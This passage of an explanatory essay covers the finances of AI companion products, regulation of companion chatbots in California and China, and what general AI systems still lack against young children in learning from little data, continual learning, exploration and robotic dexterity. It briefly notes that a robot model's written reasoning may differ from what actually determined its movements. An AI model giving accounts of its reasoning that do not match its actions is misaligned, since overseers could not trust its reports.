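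This history partly supports the argument that companions bring in money quickly, since consumers were MiniMax's main customers in early 2025. It more strongly supports the argument that general work eventually pays better. Analysts had instead expected the consumer products to earn about $123 million in 2026 and supply most of the company's growth up to 2030 (S&P Global, 2026). They also expected revenue per paying user to rise from $22 in 2025 to $40 in 2026. By June, the consumer products had earned about a third of the $123 million forecast for the year.

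Sharing a model between two businesses hasn't made either of them financially secure. MiniMax's total revenue for 2025 was $79 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it made an adjusted net loss of $293 million on revenue of $117 million. Providing the services used up 82 cents of every dollar it earned, before research costs. The c in the formula can be high, and a company pays it again for every user it adds.

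### Inflection and Pi

Inflection AI, an American company founded in 2022, tried to fund a general model through a companion. It had raised more than $1.5 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and other investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI rolls out new large language model to its Pi chatbot* (2024). It released its companion, Pi, for free in May 2023. Inflection meant Pi to be a teacher, coach and confidante, and trained it for emotional intelligence, which the company called EQ.

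In March 2024, two of Inflection's three founders and almost all its staff went to Microsoft. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft paid roughly $650 million for access to Inflection's models and for legal protections. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) said that millions of people used Pi every week, but that the company would now focus on building models for business customers.

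Britain's Competition and Markets Authority investigated the deal, and its *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) explains why Pi struggled. Pi was about as accurate as many of its rivals and was friendlier, but Inflection had failed to materially increase or sustain its user numbers. Competitors didn't see Pi's emotional intelligence as a serious threat, and the regulator found that they could easily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if customers came to value them. The regulator also knew of no objective way to measure a model's emotional intelligence, so Inflection had no score to show customers that Pi was a better companion. The COMPANIONS project had faced a similar problem when it tried to judge its prototype.

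Microsoft argued that subscriptions were unlikely to cover the cost of Inflection's models because Pi had so few users. Microsoft wanted the regulator to approve the deal, so it had an interest in making Pi look weak, but the regulator's own evidence also suggested that Pi wasn't growing. Microsoft also said it didn't want a second chatbot or Pi's users because it already had its own assistant, Copilot. In August 2024, Inflection announced a cap on the number of messages Pi would handle.

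Microsoft told the regulator that Pi was far behind Character.AI, a companion app, as well as ChatGPT, so Pi's failure isn't evidence that people don't want companions. Pi seems to have been less useful than ChatGPT and less fun than Character.AI, while Inflection was paying for its own model.

### Character.AI's deal with Google

Character.AI had far more success with users but still gave up training its own models. In 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's technology. CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal* reports that the founders went to Google. Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* (the figure is in Australian dollars) reports that Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive, told the Financial Times the company had largely abandoned the race to build language models against better-funded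 rivals.

By 2025 Character.AI relied on freely available models from DeepSeek, Meta and others, a shift from the first row of the invented example's table towards the third. Using these models cut its development costs, but it was soon considering a sale or another round of funding.

The $2.7 billion Google paid was 90 times what Character.AI was earning in a year by mid-2025, so Google can hardly have been paying for the subscription business. Google and Microsoft both hired people who knew how to build models, and neither took over the companion. Both companion makers had therefore developed expertise that was worth more to a general laboratory than the companion itself.

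### Companions inside general apps, and in toys

Adding a companion to a general app has been easy. Chinese chatbot apps let users create an agent with a few sentences of description, and Bloomberg lists virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and imitation pop idols among the favourites. Because users wrote the personas themselves, the companies spent little on inventing characters. In the United States, xAI added animated companions to its general assistant, Grok, in 2025. Everything-PR's *AI Girlfriend Marketing* (2026), a trade article, treats these companions as competitors of Replika and Character.AI.

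Companies that sell toys and other devices have a harder time covering their costs. An American company called Embodied sold Moxie, a small talking robot for children, for about $800. Moxie relied on remote computers to generate its replies. When Embodied ran out of money at the end of 2024, it could no longer pay for those computers and warned parents that the robots would probably stop working. A one-off price does not suit a companion meant to last for life well, because Wilks's furry handbag would cost its maker money every time it spoke.

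Bloomberg cites a People's Daily report that companion robots and full-size humanoids are arriving in Chinese homes in large numbers, and that two robotics industry groups want tighter ethical safeguards for them.

### Who pays for a child-like mind

Hardly anyone would buy a child-like mind for its own sake, since a machine with the understanding of a four-year-old couldn't do jobs such as accounting. Governments have therefore paid for much of the research aimed directly at reproducing a child's abilities.

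In 2018 the American military research agency DARPA announced a programme called Machine Common Sense. In one part, DARPA asked researchers for programs that learn from experience, as infants do, and acquire the expectations about objects, places and people that a child has by about 18 months. In another, it asked for a program that answers common-sense questions after reading the web. The infant part is close to what Sloman and McCarthy wanted. Companies later achieved something similar to the web-reading part by training language models for commercial reasons, with far more money than a research programme could offer.

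The Beijing institute behind Tong Tong also has state backing, so it has time to build an artificial child without considering what anyone would pay for one. The project's survival is therefore weak evidence of commercial promise.

Private investors are now funding work on two of the abilities that children have and language models lack. Some companies are building world models, which learn to predict how a scene changes when something moves or acts in it. World Labs, founded by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li and others, announced $230 million in funding in 2024. Other companies are building robots for homes and factories. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, announced in September 2025 that investors had committed more than $1 billion.

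These investors want films, games, factory labour and housework, and would value a child-like mind only as a means to those ends. Those goals could still lead to one, since a robot that empties a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen needs much of what is on Sloman's list. But its owner doesn't need it to discuss why it picked up the glasses first, or to play with water to find out how water behaves. A company will probably leave out whatever doesn't help sell the robot, so commercial work could produce a machine that handles objects as well as a child does but has very little of a child's curiosity.

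### How laws change the sums

Lawmakers have begun to treat companions as a separate kind of product. California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

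California's definition covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots that only serve customers or help with work. A general assistant that remembers its users might well fall under it, so a laboratory can't be sure of avoiding the law by not using the word "companion".

China went further in July 2026, with rules for services that offer "sustained emotional interaction". The rules exclude customer service, office work, education and scientific research, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis, send a reminder to people who have been chatting for more than two hours, and show a warning when someone seems to be growing dependent. Minors may not have AI romantic partners or virtual relatives, according to Sixth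 Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), and children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use any humanlike service.

The rules also prevent providers from training future models on sensitive conversations with users. This particularly affects companion makers, because the most informative conversations for a companion are often the most private. XiaoIce and Replika both drew on past conversations with their users.

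The big general apps reacted before the rules took effect. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tencent removed the custom agent feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June. Alibaba's Qwen planned to disable humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and its wider agent functions by 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao was to follow on 15 July. Users protested because they were about to lose their chat histories. Doubao's users would be unable to see or recover their data in the app after 15 October.

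The invented example suggests why general apps might be the first to leave. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year, or $4 for each of the 5 million companion users. The laboratory can avoid this expense by dropping the feature, and it will still have 195 million other users. A company that sells only a companion has to pay or close. Some chose to close. For example, The Indian Express' *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China* reports that NetEase Cloud Music planned to shut its companion app, Miaoshi, on 14 July.

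ByteDance's notice instead directed Doubao users to a separate companion app, which suggests that the company wanted to keep the business but move it away from its main product. If other companies do the same, companions will look more like a distinct kind of machine, even though they may run on the same model that answers office emails. The law would then have changed what people can buy, but not the order in which engineers learned to build these systems.

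### How far the money explains the order

Companies' experience since 2023 favours the argument that a general model pays for itself more easily and that companions follow as a cheap addition. Inflection couldn't fund a model with a companion, Character.AI stopped trying to, and MiniMax now earns most of its money from other products. The main exception is Microsoft's earlier XiaoIce. A rich company can pay for a companion long before it makes commercial sense, and the costs were different when a companion was largely a database.

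None of this shows whether a good companion needs general understanding. Companies would have built general models first even if a much simpler program had been just as good a companion, because the general models were worth more. Small revenues also don't mean that companions matter little to their users, most of whom pay nothing.

The financial record is least informative about the child-like mind. If such a mind arrives late, it may be because it is very hard to build or because few people have funded the work. Current investment in household robots should help separate these explanations. If robot companies spend many billions and their robots still can't cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, lack of money will no longer be a good explanation for the delay.

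## What general systems still lack in learning, memory and physical action

Most three-year-olds can learn a lot from little experience, remember what they learn, investigate things nobody has explained to them, and use their hands. A robot would need these abilities to cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, but general systems have made very uneven progress on them. In 2026 the best score on a test of exploration rose from almost zero to well over 50%, while models trained on only as many words as a child encounters still did no better than chance on questions about everyday objects.

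### Learning from little experience

The best-known test of sample efficiency in language is the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on roughly as many words as a person hears while growing up. The 2026 rules, set out in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), allow 100 million words, or 10 million on a smaller track. A model may go over its text about ten times, because the organisers think hundreds of repetitions would be unlike anything in childhood. Their standard collection has 28 million words of speech from conversations with children, plus children's stories, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and recorded dialogue.

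*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives scores for models trained on 100 million words. The table shows the organisers' simplest baseline and the paper's best new model.

| What the test asks | Guessing | Baseline | Best new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two sentences is grammatical? | 50% | 75% | 78% |
| Which sentence fits the situation described? | 50% | 54% | 55% |
| Does a new kind of thing have the properties of its category? | 50% | 56% | 58% |
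| What is in the box after several moves? | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| Which everyday physical action makes sense? | 37.5% | 37% | 40% |

The models have learned a good deal of grammar and very little else. On the second test, which covers elementary knowledge of the world, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest score on the 100-million-word leaderboard, 59.5 per cent. The last test has only 203 questions, so luck can easily move a score by three points, and a score of 40 per cent is no evidence of physical common sense.

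Results on the smaller track are similar. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading models as they stood on 8 September 2026, when their own model ranked first. The models scored 36 to 41 per cent on physical common sense and 17 to 29 per cent on keeping track of moved objects. They explain the second weakness with the example of a key that someone moves from a drawer to a box. A model that has often met "key" near "drawer" can predict many ordinary sentences correctly without learning to update the key's location. A child looking for the key would discover the mistake at once, but ordinary text rarely exposes it.

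Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude that models can learn robust grammar from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet by a method like a child's. Conversation also depends on unwritten rules, such as staying relevant. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize-winning paper on whether models detect when a speaker breaks these rules. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

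Adding pictures to the training text has not helped so far, although one might expect it to, since children see what people are talking about. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained on both images and text beat the baselines, and they have dropped the separate track for such models. This is weak evidence about children, because a photograph with a caption is a poor substitute for watching your father drop a cup while he says "oops". Charpentier and colleagues also accept that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back.

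Small models also lack large models' ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in their input. According to Charpentier and colleagues, the internal mechanism for this appears only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Language models therefore need very long training before they can learn new tasks quickly.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the most fundamental weakness of current systems is that they "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". A model may practise on every competitive programming problem and still lack the judgement of a student who has practised for a hundred hours.

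### Counting a child's data

The usual way to express the difference is to count words. BabyLM's organisers started from estimates that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. At 5 million a year, a child has heard 20 million by her fourth birthday. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts the training text of current models at trillions of words. If a large model trains on 30 trillion tokens, and a token averages three-quarters of a word, its training text contains 22.5 trillion words, about 1.1 million times as many as the child has heard. Across the full range of estimates for the child, the ratio is between 0.8 million and 2.8 million.

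This calculation treats a word a child hears as equal to a word a model reads. But a child who hears "hot" may be reaching for a kettle, and she can ask what the word means.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has argued that counting words misses most of a child's data. He compares what a four-year-old has seen with what a model has read:

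| | Four-year-old's vision | Large model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of experience | 16,000 waking hours, or 57.6 million seconds | 30 trillion tokens |
| Data in each unit | 2 million optic nerve fibres carrying 1 byte a second each | 3 bytes per token |
| Total | About 115 trillion bytes | About 90 trillion bytes |

By these figures, the child has received slightly more data than the model. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, because most of what people know about the world comes through the senses.

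The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. In an early 2024 version, LeCun assumed 10 bytes a second for each nerve fibre and used a smaller model for comparison, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model. The later rate is closer to a 2006 laboratory estimate that one human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or a little over one byte per fibre.

A more serious objection is that visual data is extremely repetitive. A child who stares at a bedroom ceiling for ten minutes receives over a billion bytes and learns almost nothing from them. LeCun replies that repetition is useful because a learner can find regularities only in data that contains them. That is a fair answer, but the repetition still makes the byte count a poor measure of how much a child can learn. Children who are blind from birth also develop ordinary common sense, so visual data can't be indispensable,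 although touch and hearing may replace much of it.

Both comparisons also start at birth, so they leave out what children inherit. If evolution equips children to expect objects to go on existing, as McCarthy thought, they don't need to discover it. A few such expectations could save a child an enormous amount of trial and error, so volume is the wrong measure here too. By volume, the human genome supplies little information. Its 3 billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 million bytes, roughly one part in 150,000 of LeCun's figure for vision, and most of them have nothing to do with the mind.

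Sutskever accepted that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. He doubted that it explains how quickly they learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. He suspects that people have a better way of learning. Andrej Karpathy, another former OpenAI researcher, told Patel in October 2025 that pretraining is "crappy evolution". If he is right, comparing a model's whole training with a single childhood is unfair, and a better comparison would be how much experience a pretrained model and a child each need to learn something new.

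### Learning during use

A three-year-old can learn to open a garden gate and still remember how a week later, without forgetting how to use a spoon. This kind of continual learning is difficult for language models. Their parameters, or weights, normally stay fixed after training, so conversations don't change them.

Developers have practical reasons for not letting a model keep learning after release. One set of weights serves millions of people, so a model that learned from all of them would mix their private information together, and a separate model for each user would be expensive to store and run. Developers also test a model for safety before they release it, and the results may no longer hold once its weights change. Microsoft had this problem in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that picked up language from people on Twitter. Users taught it racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within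 a day.

The technical problem has been known since at least 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. While learning to add two, it almost completely lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network stores all its skills in the same weights, so training on new examples can overwrite the weights an old skill depends on unless the old examples are included too. The standard remedy is to retrain on a mix of old and new material, which works but is slow and expensive.

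Modern models still forget. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Its score on the old questions fell by 89 per cent when training could change all the weights, and by 71 per cent with a popular method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

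Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Sutton and his colleagues trained a network on thousands of image-classification tasks, one after another. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on the early tasks to 77 per cent by the two-thousandth, although the tasks were no harder. Resetting a few little-used units from time to time prevented the decline.

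#### What notes can replace

Companion apps store notes about the user instead of updating the model's weights. Notes work for facts, such as the name of a user's brother, but much less well for skills. If a stroke slurs a man's speech, a daughter who talks to him every day will understand him far better after a month, even though she couldn't write down what she has learned. The app can store a note that "bisk" means biscuit, but its speech recogniser will handle new slurred words no better than it did on the first day.

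A long input is a partial substitute. Some models can take in a million tokens, which is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at an ordinary pace. From that input they can pick up a user's habits or the rules of an unfamiliar game without any change to their weights. Once the input reaches the limit, the software has to remove some of it. It can summarise the older material, but a summary of how Harold sounds would have the same limits as a note.

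#### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have tried several ways to change a model's weights without damaging what it already knows. Lin and colleagues gave their model a large memory of many small slots, and any one sentence uses only a few of them. To teach the model a new fact, they changed only the slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. The model learned the new facts about as well as with the other methods, and its score on the old questions fell by 11 per cent instead of 89.

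*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, instead changes what the model studies:

1. The model reads a passage and writes its own study notes, mostly restatements and consequences of what it has read.
2. The software trains a copy of the model on those notes.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Further training rewards the original model for notes that led to correct answers.

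The model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47 per cent after training on the improved notes. But when it studied several passages in a row, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues proposed training a model on its own answers in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They show the model a worked example, record its answers, and then train the same model to give those answers without the example. Because the answers are already close to the model's usual ones, the weights need to change less, and the model forgets less than after ordinary training on other people's answers.

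These results are encouraging, but none of the methods has yet kept one system learning for years. The methods cover a limited number of facts or skills, and a researcher decides what the model should learn. A companion would also have to decide for itself which of a day's remarks should change it permanently.

#### Sutton and Sutskever on learning on the job

Sutton regards learning during use as the core of intelligence. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, but has no goal in the world that would make one outcome better than another. It can therefore reply to somebody, but if something unexpected happens next, it doesn't learn from it. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts throughout its life. Sutton said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, since language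 is a thin layer on top.

He also argued that the world is too big for developers to train a system for all of it in advance. They can teach it what people generally like, but not the peculiarities of the people it will end up with. This limitation affects companions more than almost any other product, because a companion's job is to know one person's peculiarities.

Sutskever reached a similar position by a different argument. He pointed out that a human being knows far less than a language model and relies on learning as needed. He compared the system he would like to build to a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its makers would release it before it had learned the job, and it would then go through a period of trial and error.

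Their arguments show why learning on the job would be valuable, but they are less convincing as proof that a system needs it. A company can collect a year of its model's mistakes and train the next version on them. Many copies can then benefit from one copy's mistakes, which no child can do. Regular new versions may be good enough for general skills, but they won't be good enough for Harold's speech unless somebody trains a version for him.

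### Exploring the unfamiliar

A model with fixed weights can still work out something new within a single session. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests this ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares, has a few actions available, and must work out what the actions do, what the squares represent and how to win. In one public game, the player steers a block around a maze and discovers that certain squares change the shape of a key, which must match a door before the energy runs out.

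A player must therefore experiment, infer the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games need no language or general knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and space. They are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. People have solved all of them. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so trying actions at random until something works gets a very low score.

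The best model scored 0.50 per cent in March, according to the revised paper that introduced the test. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows the model each position, sends its choice to the game and controls what the model can remember between moves.

Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a second harness. The difference lies mostly in memory. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and it condenses a long session so that the model can continue. ARC Prize tried both at several settings of how much reasoning the model does:

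| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helps Astra a great deal when it has only its notes, but makes almost no difference when it can build on its earlier reasoning. Most of its failures on the Standard harness therefore seem to come from not carrying its discoveries forward. More reasoning also reduced the cost of the Standard test, from about $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at maximum, because Astra needed fewer actions.

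OpenAI had already argued for such a setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense long sessions. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

Critics regard the higher figure, 99.9 per cent, as inflated. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that rival developers can't use the same software and that the scores rely on heavy tuning. The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models, because they all face the same conditions. But the higher figure is at least as relevant for judging whether Astra can explore an unfamiliar game, because the Standard conditions make the model discard its reasoning between moves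 and rely on notes, a restriction no one places on a child.

Astra also explored efficiently. On 96 per cent of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who took the test, and Live Science reports that it used 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation to keep track of the position and plan ahead. Current systems therefore have this ability, at least on a screen. Astra needed a vast amount of text before it could learn so fast, but Karpathy compares that training to evolution, and by this test Astra already learns from less new experience than a typical adult.

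The games cover only part of what Gopnik means by exploration. Every game has a goal that somebody designed, and the same action in the same position always has the same result. Unlike the baby with the spoon, a player doesn't have to choose what to investigate. ARC Prize's organisers define general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, and they say that success in such closed worlds doesn't prove a machine has this ability.

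### Hands and unfamiliar homes

Brooks thinks physical skill is much further away. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he wrote that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its smooth skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He described an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson in which a person with numbed fingertips tried to light a match. She could see the match and her muscles worked normally, but she fumbled and took about four times as long.

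Brooks's argument is mostly about data. Robot companies train their machines on videos of people doing chores, or on recordings of people operating robots remotely. Video doesn't record pressure or slip. Engineers spent decades finding good ways to record speech and images before neural networks learned from them, and nothing comparable exists for touch. Brooks has predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous for close contact with people unless somebody invents new mechanical systems.

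The strongest evidence on the other side comes from π0.5, a model that the American company Physical Intelligence presented in April 2025. It was trained on general text and images as well as recordings from robots. It controlled a two-armed robot on wheels that put dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. When the company increased the number of homes in the training data to about a hundred, the robot did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home.

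A later model, π*0.6, learned from practice. Robots attempted a task, human operators corrected some of their mistakes, and the company retrained the model on the successes, failures and corrections. On the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled the work the robots finished in an hour. These results, which come from the company itself, show that a robot can use some household skills in an unfamiliar room, though putting dishes in a sink is much easier than washing them.

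Robots have done worse on harder household tests. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, robots in a simulated home had to complete 50 long chores. The winning entry, built on π0.5, scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks.

General models improved quickly at controlling robots in November 2026. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives its score as 64.9 per cent, against 29.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6 for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released only in September. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, adds that the model beat most systems built to control robots. It also used real machines to unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube, and did well on robot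 tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

That is a remarkable result for a general model, and it weakens any claim that robots need better touch data before they can manipulate objects usefully. It doesn't refute Brooks's prediction, which is about robots in everyday use. RoboDojo is a simulation, and the bottle-cap demonstration involved a stationary object with no child nearby.

Factories provide the best evidence of robots working reliably. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. A factory can arrange its parts to suit a robot and have someone deal with the remaining 4 per cent. At the same success rate, a home robot that picked up fifty cups and glasses a day would fail about twice daily.

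### Sloman's ladder in 2026

The ladder scenarios combine these abilities, and existing robotics projects help illustrate them. In 2024 Dylan Vogel and colleagues at ETH Zurich fitted a four-legged robot with hooked feet, and it climbed ladders successfully about 90 per cent of the time. In *Can robots assemble an IKEA chair?* (2018), Francisco Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues had two robot arms put together a chair frame in about twenty minutes, though the researchers had programmed the order of the steps. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before it moves.

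In the table, "done" means a machine has done everything the scenario requires. "Partly done" means a machine has shown the main ability in another setting, in simulation or only in words.

| Scenario | Mark | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Climb a ladder that is in place and fetch the box | Partly done | Vogel and colleagues: climbing, without a box to fetch |
| Move the ladder after failing to reach | Partly done | ARC Prize: Astra repairs its plans, in screen games |
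| Bring the ladder from across the room | Partly done | Beijing institute: Tong Tong fetches a stool, in simulation |
| Say why it is climbing | Partly done | Google DeepMind: a robot model states its reasoning |
| Say why it is moving the ladder | Partly done | The same model |
| Say whether a ladder flat against the wall is safe | Done, in words | Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks for common sense |
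| Say what happens if its foot is further out | Done, in words | The same test |
| Suggest moving another child's ladder and offer to hold it | Not shown | Zhao and colleagues: very low scores for unprompted help |
| Build a ladder from parts | Partly done | Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues: a chair, in a fixed order |
| Refuse to climb when the rungs are loose | Not shown | Liu and colleagues: models are poor at noticing mistakes |
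| Explain why loose rungs are unsafe | Partly done | Hendrycks and colleagues: in words, once someone mentions them |
| Suggest a remedy such as glue or nails | Partly done | The same test |
| Warn another child about the loose rungs | Not shown | Zhao and colleagues: very low scores for unprompted warnings |
| Become faster with practice | Partly done | Physical Intelligence: through retraining between sessions |

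Some of these marks are generous. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues covers everyday physics in general, so the marks for questions about ladders are based on the assumption that a model can answer those too. A robot model's written reasoning may also differ from what determined its movements. Sloman wanted the system that acted to explain its own action, and he expected it to pick out the relevant cause. For example, a child who offers to hold the ladder should be able to say that this stops it from tipping over, which is a different danger from its foot sliding away.

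The marks in the table also come from many separate machines. The climbing robot can't discuss what it is doing, and the arms that built the chair would be no use with a ladder. No single machine has come close to handling all the scenarios without special preparation for each, as Sloman requires. The three scenarios marked "not shown" all require a machine to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out, usually on behalf of somebody else, which is also what a helpful companion most needs to do.

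### More of the same, or something new

People who expect present methods to close these gaps can point to how fast scores have risen. ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to expose a basic weakness, but the best score on the Standard harness rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in under six months. On RoboDojo, a general model more than doubled its predecessor's score in about two months. Alex Albert of Anthropic said that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too", meaning that large general models will overtake systems designed specifically for robots. On this view, longer inputs and better notes will provide most of what continual learning would, and regular new versions will provide the rest.

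Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, disagrees with this use of it. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Sutskever said that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research. He expected making current systems a hundred times larger to change a good deal, but not to transform what they can do.

LeCun wants models that learn how the world behaves mainly by watching it. V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta released in June 2025, is an early example. It trained on more than a million hours of video, learning to predict the missing parts of a scene in an abstract form that omits unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves. After training on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control arms in laboratories it had never seen. It picked objects up and put them in the right place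 in roughly 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. It needed little robot data, but the tasks were simple, and a general language model has since done more complicated tasks with robot arms.

Evidence from 2026 favours scaling for exploration and, more tentatively, for controlling robots. It favours new methods for learning from little data, because BabyLM's models have stayed near chance on physical common sense. It also favours them for learning during use, because larger models still forget when their weights change. Astra's higher score, however, depended on both scale and a new method. It came from letting a large model keep its reasoning, which would have achieved little with a small model.

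Testing a robot with fixed weights in one home for a year would help to separate the views. If notes and a long input are enough, the robot should get steadily better at opening an awkward drawer and understanding its owner's speech. If Sutton is right, it will continue to struggle with the drawer even with an excellent record of it.
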